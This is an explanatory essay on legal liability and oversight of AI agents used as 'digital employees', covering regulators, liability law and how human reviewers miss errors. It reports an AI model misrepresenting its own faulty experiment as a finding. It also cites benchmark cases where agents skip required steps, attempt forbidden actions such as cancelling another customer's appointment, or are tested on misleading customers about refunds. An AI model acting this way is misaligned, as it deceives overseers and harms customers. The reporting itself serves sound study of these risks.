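On the day of the Muse launch, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published its expectations for financial firms in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (FCA, 2026). According to *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026), a firm and its senior managers remain responsible for compliance whether the firm built the system or bought it. Firms should be able to show that they understand how much autonomy a system has, what risks it creates and which controls it needs, in normal operation and under stress.

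The FCA relies here on existing rules, chiefly the Consumer Duty and the regime for senior managers. The Consumer Duty requires firms to avoid causing customers foreseeable harm and to support them in pursuing their financial goals. The regime for senior managers makes named people answerable for particular parts of a firm. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, the FCA can act against that manager personally for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it, and blaming an AI agent is a poor defence for a manager who is responsible for that agent.

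Customers cannot sue directly for a breach of the Consumer Duty. They can complain for free to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can order a firm to compensate them.

The FCA also wants firms to prepare to deal with customers' own agents. Albu lists questions a firm should be able to answer, such as how it would know it is dealing with an agent, what the customer has authorised the agent to do and whether to accept payments on its instructions. A bank may soon have its own agent on one side of a payment and a customer's agent on the other. It could then be responsible for supervising its own agent while being unsure whether the customer's agent has authority to act.

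American brokers have an older duty of the same kind. Rule 3110 of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry's self-regulatory body, requires each firm to run a system of supervision reasonably designed to achieve compliance with the securities laws, and leaves final responsibility with the firm. In a June 2024 notice, FINRA reminded firms that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology. Its 2026 oversight report discusses AI agents separately, warning that they may act without human approval or beyond the authority their user intended, and that their chains of decisions can be hard to trace. The report suggests that firms consider restricting what agents can reach, logging what they do and deciding where a person must approve an action. Investors generally cannot sue over a breach of FINRA's rules as such, but they can cite the rules in arbitration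 as evidence of how a careful broker behaves.

### The EU and Singapore

The EU's AI Act imposes detailed duties on deployers, mostly for systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 26, deployers of these systems must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to competent people with the authority to intervene, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. They must also tell the provider and the authorities about any serious incident they find. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

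These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. In May the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products like lifts and medical devices.

Most digital employees fall outside the EU AI Act's high-risk rules. An agent that ranks job applicants or scores individuals for loans is high-risk, but one that answers support questions, sells software or pays suppliers usually is not. For agents that are not high-risk, the Act's most relevant rule has applied since August 2026. It requires providers to design systems that deal directly with people so that those people know they are talking to AI, unless it is obvious. "Sam from support" would have been a problem under that rule. The Act gives an injured customer no claim for damages, so anyone who wants compensation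 must use national law.

In January 2026 Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary governance framework for agentic AI. It advises companies to assess the risks in advance, limit an agent's access to tools and data, make particular people accountable, test and monitor the agent, and give users the information they need to use it responsibly. The authority recommends human approval at significant points, such as before a payment or an irreversible action, and warns that reviewers tend to trust a system that has usually been right. Companies face no penalty for ignoring the framework, but they remain legally responsible for what their agents do.

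Its advice fits the property manager's situation better than most of the European rules do. A deployer that followed it would probably have asked whether the agent should be able to reopen a valve at all.

### A warning from the FTC chairman

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said in September that businesses using AI agents cannot abdicate responsibility when something goes wrong, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Chair Says Companies Cannot Blame AI Agents for Their Actions* (2026).

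The remarks suggest how the chairman would apply the existing ban, which covers deceptive statements to customers whatever tool the business used to make them. They do not bind courts, give customers a right to compensation or commit the FTC to bringing a case. Only the FTC can enforce the ban, so a misled customer who wants to sue must rely on a state consumer statute, a contract or the law of misrepresentation.

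### Directors

Company directors owe their duties to the company, so an outsider like the bookshop can rarely use them. But the company, its liquidator or its shareholders may pursue directors after AI agents have caused large losses.

In England, directors must use reasonable care, skill and diligence. They may delegate work, but must still supervise those who do it. After the trader Nick Leeson brought down Barings Bank with losses that his superiors in London had not noticed, the High Court disqualified three of the bank's former directors for failing to supervise properly. A director who must supervise a trusted employee's work will probably still have to supervise that work when software does it.

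Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, has more lenient rules for directors. Under the *Caremark* line of cases, shareholders who sue over poor oversight must show that directors acted in bad faith, for example by making no effort to set up a reporting system or by knowingly ignoring its warnings. Choosing a mediocre agent would not be bad faith, but doing nothing after months of reports that the agent was paying the wrong suppliers might be.

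## How many mistakes human supervision catches

Having a person approve every valve reopening protects the bookshop only if that person refuses the wrong ones. The value of supervising an AI agent therefore depends on how often it makes mistakes and how many of them the reviewer notices. Researchers have measured both, though mostly in settings that differ from a shop's refund desk.

### Freelance projects and research work

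*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on 240 projects that human professionals had already finished, in fields including architecture, video and data analysis. Half of the projects had taken the professional more than 11.5 hours. Each agent got the original brief and files, and three evaluators decided by majority whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least equal to the human's. In October 2025 the best of six agents met this standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both its Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

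Fable 5.2 therefore failed on almost 59% of the projects, but that is not a support agent's error rate, because the index leaves out work with clients or as part of a team, which is most of what digital employees do. Many of the failures in the index were also easy to see. In the 2025 tests, evaluators found that 35.7% of the agents' work was incomplete and 17.6% had corrupt or unusable files. Mistakes in support work can be harder to spot, because a wrongly refused refund looks much like a correctly refused one.

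The evaluators also had a human's finished version to compare with the agent's. They needed 11.4 minutes on average and agreed with one another 94.4% of the time. A supervisor in a company rarely has the right answer available, and working it out can mean redoing the job.

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tested models on its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an October test in which six models attempted 11 tasks, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Each model had one attempt, no human help and roughly the information a new hire would get. The two leaders, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria Epoch would use to judge an employee. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, write that the organisation would have rejected or revised the work on every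 task if a human had handed it in.

Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch retested six models in November and none met its standard for employees. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of standard benchmarks. A deployer that picks a model by its benchmark scores may therefore badly misjudge how much correction the model's work will need. However, Epoch's tasks are few and research-heavy, and involve no customers or payments.

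In the October test, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and allowed them so little text that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A supervisor who read only its report would have seen a plausible result and no sign of the faulty set-up.

### Customer service

*CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) comes closer to the work of a digital employee. Six agents each attempted 555 tasks in simulated business software, and the benchmark checks both what each agent did in the software and what it told the customer. On 23 to 40 tasks per agent, the reply passed although the agent had skipped a required operation or done it too few times. A supervisor who reads the conversations but not the software records would miss these errors. On another three to seven tasks per agent, the reply passed although the agent had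 attempted something forbidden. For example, GPT-5.5 tried twice to cancel another customer's appointment.

*An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) includes refund tasks that test whether an agent misleads customers. In one, a customer demands a refund far above the agent's limit, and the agent answers wrongly if it promises the money or claims that the request has gone to the finance department. In another, the company has instructed the agent never to admit that a refund was denied and to say that finance has the request, though nobody has sent it there. A reviewer who only checks whether the agent followed its instructions would approve a reply that misleads the customer.

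Customer service staff must also follow steps that don't change the outcome, such as explaining a bank customer's rights before disputing a payment. *CXBench* (2026) scores agents on these steps as well as on the result, using 120 tasks in banking, insurance, healthcare and other regulated services. An agent that files the dispute correctly can still fail if it skips the explanation. According to the paper, a good score does not show that a real deployment is lawful.

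These benchmarks use simulated or staged cases, and their designers include difficult ones on purpose. They show which mistakes agents make, but a shop can't assume its own error rate will match the benchmark results, because its customers, settings and instructions are different.

### Why reviewers miss errors

People check less carefully when a computer has already given an answer. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students monitor a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that was usually but not always right. Students with the aid noticed 59% of the events it failed to flag, while students without it, who had the same instruments, noticed 97% of them.

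Experience helps people catch an AI system's mistakes, but even experts miss many of them. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate breast scans alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, inexperienced and very experienced radiologists both gave the correct rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the inexperienced ones were correct about 20% of the time and the very experienced ones about 45%.

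Rare errors are particularly hard to find. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools in images that resembled airport baggage scans. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. The mistakes of a refund agent that is right 98.5% of the time are nearly that rare, so reviewers may miss a larger share of mistakes when an agent is more accurate.

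Motivation may matter too. In a preregistered experiment that Brookings describes, people put less effort into a task when they thought AI had done the creative part. Checking refunds is hardly creative work, so this experiment is weaker evidence about a refund desk than the baggage experiment is.

Approval habits also change with experience. By default, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code asks for permission before each action, and Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, reports that users approve 93% of these requests. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, Anthropic's study of millions of interactions with its models (reposted by The Greek Courier, 2026), reports that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with at least 750 sessions in more than 40%. Anthropic points out that some of the increase may come from people learning how to change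 the setting.

Over the same period, the rate at which users interrupt the agent rises from 5% to about 9%, according to a summary on jc-aiwiki, a personal wiki. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* describes the same shift, with users no longer approving each step but stepping in when something looks unusual. This is a sensible way to supervise a program you are watching, but it is hard to apply to a refund agent that handles hundreds of conversations at once, because nobody sees a mistake in time to interrupt.

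The 93% figure does not prove that users approve without looking. A perfect reviewer of the refund agent would approve 98.5% of its decisions and a careless one 100%, so a manager could barely tell them apart by their approval rates. A better test is to plant known errors among the cases and count how many the reviewer catches. Airports test baggage screeners this way, using software that adds images of weapons to real scans.

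### What the word "employee" does to a reviewer

*Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether calling an AI an employee changes how people check its work. Of 1,261 managers surveyed in human resources and finance, 23% said their organisation lists AI agents on its organisation or workflow charts. In the experiment that followed, 813 managers had 20 minutes to review up to five documents with planted mistakes. Every group received the same documents, but some managers read that an AI tool had drafted them, some that an AI employee called ALEX-3 had, and some that a human employee called Alex had.

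Managers in the "AI tool" group were mediocre reviewers, scoring 0.48 on average on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed errors and false alarms. The "AI employee" label made no statistically significant difference to the main outcomes across the whole sample.

Managers whose employers already had AI agents on the organisation chart scored about 16% lower when they believed that an AI employee had written the documents than when they believed an AI tool had. Their requests for a further review rose from 50% to 72%, even though an unnecessary request cost them money. They also assigned about 9 percentage points less of the responsibility to themselves and 8 points more to the AI system.

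The paper is preliminary. If the 23% share held among the final participants, the result rests on about 190 managers split between three groups. The researchers also did not decide which organisations put agents on their charts, so managers at those organisations may differ from the others in ways nobody measured. Wiles and colleagues checked company size, industry and the managers' own use of AI, and none of these reproduced the pattern. Asking for another review can also be the right decision for someone who has missed half the errors, although a colleague then has to do that review.

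The researchers' explanation is that people expect to check a tool's output themselves, as they would check a spreadsheet, but expect an employee to answer for their own work. One manager told them that when the AI errs, "it's not on you as a human, it's on the technology". According to MIT IDE, another told them that people at the company ask why Kevin, an AI agent, made a mistake. Matthew Kropp, one of the paper's four authors, told Fortune (2026) that this would lead to people in an organisation "passing the buck".

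Companies that call AI agents employees hope to make AI feel less foreign to their staff. The BCG Henderson Institute, where three of the authors work, reports that the label did not meaningfully raise people's intention to adopt the technology. Even if a reviewer believes Kevin is responsible, the company still pays for the errors the reviewer lets through.

### What a check is worth

Suppose an online shop's agent makes 20,000 refund decisions a month and gets 1.5% of them wrong. Those 300 errors cost an average of $100 each, or $30,000 a month. Suppose also that reviewers spend three minutes on each case they check and catch 80% of the errors in those cases in time to prevent the loss.

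If the shop checks a random 5% of decisions, reviewers see 1,000 cases containing about 15 errors. They find 12, which saves $1,200 for 50 hours' work. The shop may instead know which 10% of cases hold 60% of the error value, perhaps large refunds and claims based on a photograph. If reviewers check those 2,000 cases, which contain $18,000 of errors, they save $14,400 in 100 hours. The table also shows reviewers' pay at $30 an hour, and the savings if they notice only half as many errors.

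| Monthly check | Cases | Hours | Pay | Saved if reviewers spot 80% | Saved if they spot 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random 5% | 1,000 | 50 | $1,500 | $1,200 | $600 |
| Riskiest 10% | 2,000 | 100 | $3,000 | $14,400 | $7,200 |
| Every decision | 20,000 | 1,000 | $30,000 | $24,000 | $12,000 |

Checking every case costs more than it saves, even with good reviewers, and would take about six full-time staff. Checking only the riskiest tenth pays for itself in both columns. Judging by the baggage experiment, reviewers should also be better at spotting errors in this group, because errors are more common there. If every error costs the same, 9% of the selected cases are wrong, compared with 1.5% of a random sample.

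The cost of the "employee" label can be estimated in the same way. If the label cut the 80% catch rate by the 16% that Wiles and colleagues measured in the affected organisations, checking the riskiest cases would save about $12,100 instead of $14,400. This is only a rough guide because their 16% refers to a combined score, not the catch rate alone.

The random check appears to lose $300 a month, but the shop needs it to learn its error rate. If reviewers find 12 errors in 1,000 cases and know they catch 80% of errors, they can estimate that 1.5% of decisions are wrong. The estimate is rough, since they could easily have found anywhere from 5 to 19 errors by chance. The check would still reveal a large jump in errors, including errors in cases nobody had thought risky.

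Random checks can also reveal that many errors share a cause. If a mistyped return window produces 200 of the 300 errors, about ten of those 200 will appear in the sample. A reviewer who notices the pattern can have the setting corrected, which prevents $20,000 of errors in the following month. The table does not include this benefit.

The calculation also treats every error as the shop's loss, but when a refund is wrongly refused, the customer loses $100 and the shop keeps it unless the customer complains. A shop that chooses which cases to check by how much it could lose will check payments and ignore refusals. Of the 300 errors, it would mostly find those that cost it money, and its customers would bear the rest. To protect its customers too, the shop has to include refusals in the cases it checks, even though correcting the wrong ones adds to its costs.

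### The supervisor who takes the blame

Many companies respond to the risk by naming a human supervisor for each agent. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, warned that the human operator nearest to a failure can take the blame for it, despite having had little control over the system. This protects the system and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects passengers by absorbing the force of a crash.

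One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Early accounts blamed the operators, who had misjudged what was happening in the reactor. But a relief valve was stuck open, and its light in the control room went out when the system signalled the valve to close, whether or not it had closed. A supervisor who reads in a log that an agent "sent the request to Finance" is in a similar position if the log records only the agent's own account.

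A supervisor of digital employees can also lack time. Someone with ten hours a month to review the shop's 20,000 refund decisions has 1.8 seconds for each. If that person's name appears on every approval, investigators will find a human who approved the error and may not ask who set the ten-hour limit. Under English law, the employer could in principle recover its loss from a careless employee, although employers rarely do.

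A human supervisor can be at fault and still absorb blame that others share. In 2018 a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Arizona. The safety driver had been looking at her phone, and federal investigators concluded that an attentive driver would probably have avoided the crash. They also criticised Uber for not monitoring its drivers or guarding against their growing complacency about the automation. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

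Calling an AI agent an "employee" creates the reverse of the problem in Elish's cases, where a person takes the blame for a system. ISPR's *AI agents are not your "coworkers"* (2026) warns that AI agents may become convenient to blame for bad human decisions and poor oversight. At Kevin's company, the software takes the blame for the people around it. In both situations, whoever chose the agent and set the reviewers' hours escapes attention.

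The argument for making one person responsible for an AI agent is that otherwise nobody acts. John Darley and Bibb Latané (1968) had students overhear what sounded like another participant having a seizure. Of those who thought only they could hear it, 85% reported it before it ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others could hear it too. A shared inbox of warnings from an AI agent encourages the same inaction. Wiles and colleagues also recommend making one person ultimately responsible for each agent's work, and setting review standards that stop people from passing cases on instead of checking them.

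Both arguments can be right, because Elish objects to responsibility without control. If the shop gave its named supervisor the 100 hours that the riskiest cases need, access to the order data behind each decision and the power to pause the agent without asking permission, that person could fairly be blamed for ignoring a run of wrong refusals. With ten hours and no power to pause the agent, the same supervisor could not prevent most of the errors, and whoever set the budget would be responsible for leaving them in that position.

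## Claims against the vendor and the maker of the AI model

Most people harmed by an AI agent will sue the deployer, because it is the company they dealt with. Suing the deployer does little good if it is a one-person business with no money, or if it took every reasonable care, as the property manager did in the flood example. The vendor may have been careless even if the deployer was not, and it often has more money.

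A vendor's mistake can affect many shops but cause too little loss at each one for its customers to sue separately. Suppose a faulty update makes a support agent wrongly refuse 50 refunds of $60 at each of 2,000 shops. The customers lose $3,000 at each shop, which would not pay a lawyer for long, but $6 million in total. A single lawsuit against the vendor might be worth bringing. However, the customers have no contract with the vendor, so they need some other legal ground.

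### The job applicant who sued the software company

Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that screened applicants with software from the American company Workday. He says that every application was rejected, often within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers (Chang, 2026, *Algorithm as Agent*).

American federal law forbids employers to discriminate by race, sex, disability or age. Workday would not have been Mobley's employer, but the main statute, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, defines an employer to include "any agent" of one, and the statutes on age and disability have similar wording. Mobley argued that the employers had given Workday the job of rejecting applicants, which made the company their agent. DeMott's objection that software cannot be a legal agent did not apply, because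 Mobley was calling the company the agent, not its program.

In July 2024 Rita Lin, a federal judge in Northern California, let the case go ahead on that theory. She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but kept those of disparate impact, where a practice disadvantages a protected group regardless of intent. The law firm Akin notes that the ruling relied heavily on how much deciding the software did. Lin wrote that it was "participating in the decisionmaking process" rather than just applying the employers' criteria by rote. A spreadsheet's maker would not be an employer's agent if the employer used the spreadsheet to sort applicants by birth date and drop everyone over forty.

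In May 2025 Judge Lin gave preliminary certification to a nationwide collective action on the age claim. People have to choose to join such an action, and preliminary certification lets the plaintiffs notify those who might want to join. The judge can still break up the group later. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) believed it was the first certification of its kind in a case about AI in hiring. Workday had disclosed that its software processed about 1.1 billion applications during the relevant period.

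In January 2026 Workday argued that the age discrimination statute gives job applicants no claim for disparate impact, and HR Dive reports that it could cite two federal appeals courts that agree. The district court did not accept the argument, and in March Workday asked for permission to appeal before trial. Bussing's *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* sums up the effect of the court's 6 March order as "not much, carry on", though some commentators thought it more significant. In June a judge refused to dismiss the claims under Californian law, because Workday has its headquarters in the state, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminated against anybody.

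Mobley's theory is weakest on control, because a legal agent works under its principal's control but an employer cannot see how Workday's software scores an applicant. Chang, who supports the theory, replies that the law requires only a right to control the agent, even if the principal seldom uses it. An employer can switch off features, audit the results, overrule a rejection or end the contract. Where the software only makes recommendations, Chang would still treat the vendor as an agent if recruiters almost never overrule them. The theory does not extend to a developer that publishes a model for anyone to download, because the employer has delegated nothing to that developer.

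### Why the argument does little for a shop's customer

All of this would fit a shop's AI refund agent quite well. The shop hands over a job its own staff used to do, and the software decides cases that no person sees. But agency mattered in Mobley only because a statute extends the employer's duty to its agents, and the general law has no such rule. Someone who makes a contract on behalf of a known principal is not normally a party to it. When a shop assistant refuses a refund, the customer's claim is against the shop, and the same would be true if a court called the vendor the shop's agent.

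| Work | Mistake | Would Mobley's reasoning make the vendor liable? |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Screens out older applicants | Yes, if his theory survives, because the statute covers an employer's agents |
| Sales | Quotes chairs at 40% off, and the wholesaler refuses to deliver | No, the contract is with the wholesaler |
| Support | Refuses a refund the shop owes | No, the contract is with the shop |
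| Finance | Pays the wrong supplier | No, the right supplier can still demand its money from the deployer |
| Collecting consumers' debts | Threatens a lawsuit that nobody intends to bring | Possibly, because federal law regulates companies that regularly collect debts owed to others |

As the last row shows, an outsider should look for a statute that regulates the activity no matter who carries it out. In 2023 a federal judge in Massachusetts allowed a Fair Housing Act claim against SafeRent, whose software scored prospective tenants for landlords. SafeRent settled the following year for about $2.3 million. Vendors of AI sales agents that phone people face a similar risk. Under federal law, a person who gets certain artificial-voice calls without having consented can claim $500 per call, and a platform that is closely enough involved in placing a call can count as the caller. Ten thousand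 such calls could cost $5 million even if nobody who answered lost money.

### A careless vendor or model developer

Without a statute of this kind, the outsider has to prove negligence. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce thinks that the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable. A vendor whose program only suggests reopening a valve can expect a person to check first, but a vendor whose agent reopens the valve itself has chosen to do without that check.

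The Taskforce sees less legal risk for the makers of foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other companies build products. According to A&O Shearman, the Taskforce thinks such a developer is unlikely to owe a duty of care for harm from unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses. Foundation models have so many uses that a claimant may struggle to show that the developer should have foreseen a particular one. Whittaker reads the Taskforce's statement as putting more of the risk on careless users and on companies that make narrow applications.

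These two views give different answers when an agent's autonomy comes mostly from its model. There is a case for holding Anthropic responsible for Payouts' accounts agents, because planning by its model Claude lets them work alone, but also for holding Payouts responsible, because it chose to use that planning for supplier invoices. Under the Taskforce's approach, the vendor would usually be the better target for a claim. How well the model developer is protected should depend on the uses it sells the model for. OpenAI invites businesses to "hire AI coworkers" on its own platform, so it could hardly argue that a mistake in customer support was unforeseeable, though it might well argue that a flooded bookshop was.

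A&O Shearman also reports that an application developer is more likely to have taken on a duty if it has already released updates to reduce a risk. This probably gives vendors only a small incentive to leave faults unfixed, because vendors that host their agents update them all the time, and ignoring a known fault is careless in itself.

Suppose the vendor of the property manager's agent had released an update that made it worse at reading plumbers' notes, and had tested the update only on emails from tenants. The bookshop would then have a good claim against the vendor, however careful the property manager had been. But it would need the vendor's test records, which it might not see until well into a lawsuit. It would also need an expert to explain them, whose fees could easily equal the $40,000 value of the ruined books. If the vendor had tested the update properly and the property manager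 had also been careful, the bookshop would have no good claim against either.

### Losing money and nothing else

The bookshop lost property, but most people harmed by a digital employee's mistakes lose only money, and courts seldom award damages for such losses in negligence. In *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973), careless contractors cut the electricity cable to an English factory while the factory was melting metal. The factory recovered £368 for the damaged metal and £400 for the lost profit on that batch. The Court of Appeal refused to award the £1,767 of profit lost on four more batches that the factory could not start while the power was off, because that loss did not follow from damage to its property.

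A negligence claimant who has lost only money normally has to show, as in *Hedley Byrne*, that the defendant took on responsibility towards them. English judges are slow to find this where the parties have arranged their business in a chain of contracts, as the shop, vendor and model developer have. Bristows, summarising the Taskforce's draft, reports that the negligence analysis is essentially the same for physical and economic loss, but that is true only of the list of things to prove.

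The rule exists because judges worry that one careless act could cost an unlimited number of people money. It is meant to keep out cases like the update that cost customers $6 million, even though these are the cases in which suing the vendor makes most sense. The customers could fairly answer that their losses are limited, since the shops' records may list every refusal and its amount. But courts apply the rule to whole classes of cases and seldom ask whether one defendant's damages would have been manageable.

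California has been more flexible. In *J'Aire v. Gregory* (1979), a restaurant lost business because a contractor was slow to renovate its premises. The contractor worked for the landlord and had no contract with the restaurant, but the state's Supreme Court let the restaurant sue. Later courts have read the case narrowly and asked whether the particular transaction was intended to benefit the claimant. A vendor would argue that it was working for the shop, which bought the agent to save money on answering customers.

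French law gives the most help to people outside a contract. Since 2006, the country's highest civil court has held that they can sue over a breach that caused them loss, including financial loss. A French customer could therefore sue the vendor for failing to give the shop a working agent. But since 2024 the court has let the defendant rely on the contract's limits on liability, so a cap the shop agreed to can also bind the customer.

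### Europe's new law on defective software

Product liability makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they were careful, which is what the bookshop needed. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) expressly extends it to software, including AI systems and software used over the internet. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to bring their laws into line, according to Inside Privacy. The directive applies to products placed on the market after that date, and the 1985 directive still governs older ones. Vendors change their agents constantly, so disputes will arise over when an update is big enough to make an old agent a new product.

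The manufacturer is whoever develops the product or puts its own name on it. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) stresses that companies selling agents under their own brand are therefore liable without fault, even if somebody else built the software. The maker of a defective component is liable too, and an injured person can claim the whole sum from either company. A model developer may be more exposed here than under English negligence law, because the claimant need not show that it was careless. The claimant must still show that the model itself was defective, which a court decides by considering its foreseeable use, among other things.

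A deployer that substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then puts it into service takes on the manufacturer's liability, even if it did not intend to. If the property manager had bought an agent for answering emails and connected it to the building's valves in a way the vendor had neither foreseen nor approved, the property manager might be the company to sue.

A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect. An agent isn't defective merely because a better version came out later, and the public presumably accepts that software sometimes fails. But people are entitled to expect more safety from software that controls water or electricity than from software that writes emails. The vendor cannot use a contract to exclude or cap its liability for a defective product.

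The directive's main limit is the kinds of loss it covers. These are death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data, and only human beings can claim compensation. It excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes and data used for professional purposes. Under its preamble, pure economic loss, breaches of privacy and discrimination do not trigger liability by themselves. The tenant whose sofa was under the leak could therefore claim, but the bookshop could not, because its stock was business property. Mobley could not have used the directive either, because his claim was for discrimination.

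Vendors and customers will also dispute whether a wrong answer makes the software defective. The directive's preamble excludes information from the definition of a product. In *Krone* (2021), a newspaper column advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic reaction, but the EU's Court of Justice held that the newspaper was not a defective product. If a support agent tells a customer to mix two cleaning fluids that together give off poisonous gas, the vendor will cite *Krone*. The customer will answer that the software wrote the sentence itself, so the defect was in the software. The customer seems to have the better argument, since the directive expressly covers AI systems, many of which do little except produce text.

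### The directive that Europe dropped

The proposed AI Liability Directive would have applied to claims based on fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. In some circumstances, once the claimant had proved a breach of duty, courts would also have presumed that the breach caused the AI's harmful output. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

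The withdrawal has cost people with a claim under the product directive little, because that directive has its own disclosure rules and presumptions, including for cases too technically complex for a claimant to prove. It hurts people who must rely on fault, such as the bookshop, or a French customer with a purely financial loss. But the withdrawn proposal would only have helped them prove a claim they already had. A customer whose national law does not compensate economic loss would have gained nothing, and the proposal's disclosure rules would not have applied to most support and accounts agents, because they are not high-risk systems.

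The argument has since reopened. In an interview with Jahangir (2026), *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist member of the European Parliament, discussed the gaps the withdrawal left and the case for a new approach. Later in October, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that lawmakers were split over bringing the rules back. A Green member dismissed the idea that liability is bad for innovation, saying that "if a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative".

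### Britain and the United States

Britain left the EU before the new directive and still uses the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which applies to goods and electricity. Software inside a machine can make the machine defective, but it is doubtful whether an agent that a business rents over the internet counts as goods. The Act does not cover damage to business property, or damage to private property of £275 or less. The Law Commission, which advises on reforming English law, is reviewing the Act, including how it should apply to software and AI.

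In the United States, product liability is mostly state law, and courts have traditionally thought of a product as a physical thing. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a federal appeals court rejected a claim over an algorithm that helped New Jersey judges decide which defendants to release before trial. The claim arose from a murder that a released man had allegedly committed. The court held that the algorithm was not a product under the state's law, partly because it was neither tangible nor sold commercially.

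*Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), by contrast, allowed product liability claims over the design of a chatbot app, though not over the ideas its chatbots expressed. A fourteen-year-old boy in Florida had killed himself after months of conversation with a chatbot, and his mother sued the app's maker and Google. The judge also let a claim proceed that Google was liable as the maker of a component. The parties settled in January 2026, before any trial, and a ruling at this early stage does not bind other courts. It suggests, however, that American judges may consider what went wrong in the software as well as whether it is tangible.

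The table assumes that a defect in an agent caused each loss.

| Loss | New EU directive | UK Act of 1987 | American product liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| An electrician's injury, after the agent sent him to a live circuit | Covered | Covered if the software counts as goods | Covered if the software counts as a product |
| A tenant's ruined $600 sofa | Covered | Covered if the software counts as goods | Covered if the software counts as a product |
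| The bookshop's $40,000 of stock | Excluded | Excluded | Covered if the software counts as a product |
| A $60 refund the agent wrongly refused | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded in most states |
| $9,000 the agent paid to the wrong supplier | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded in most states |

Most of a digital employee's mistakes fall in the last two rows. Legislators wrote these laws for products like exploding bottles and faulty brakes, and extending them to software has not changed which kinds of harm they compensate.

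### The sales agent that needed "zero management"

A vendor also answers for what it says about its own product. Air AI, a company in Phoenix, sold "conversational AI" that was supposed to do a sales representative's whole job by telephone. The US Federal Trade Commission's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgments, and Other Relief* (2025) quotes advertising that contrasted human salespeople, who need training and leave, with an AI that "requires zero management" and brings "Zero HR liability".

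Air AI sold packages that combined its AI with business coaching for $15,000 to $30,000, and licences to resell the AI for up to $100,000. The FTC alleged that the software often could not place calls, book appointments or take down an email address. One buyer spent months building a test agent for a construction company. The agent read out parts of its script that were not meant for the caller, hung up on people and made up answers to questions he had not prepared for. The FTC also alleged that Air AI made false promises about earnings and rarely honoured its guarantee of a full refund. According to the FTC, customers paid roughly $19 million in total.

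Air AI and its owners settled in March 2026. The FTC announced that the proposed court order set a judgment of $18 million but suspended most of it because the defendants could not pay. They had to hand over $50,000, which is half the price of one top licence and about a quarter of one per cent of the $19 million. The order also banned them from selling business opportunities. Buyers could therefore recover little from Air AI, just as a flooded neighbour could recover little from a deployer with no money.

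The FTC had brought eleven other cases over exaggerated claims about AI since 2024, according to DLA Piper (2025). One was against DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer" and paid $193,000. The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether the product's work matched a human lawyer's. American advertising law requires a seller to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. Payouts' figure of 97.2% correct at the first try is therefore lawful if the company has sound measurements to support it. "Zero human intervention" is also a factual claim, and a vendor that knows its agent needs checking should not make it.

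These cases protect the businesses that buy agents, which may also have a claim under their contracts. They don't directly help the shop's customer, but an outsider can still use the advertising. If the vendor of the property manager's agent had advertised that the agent needed no supervision, the vendor would have trouble blaming the flood on the property manager's failure to supervise it. Under the EU directive, a court deciding whether a product is defective considers, among other things, how the manufacturer presents it.

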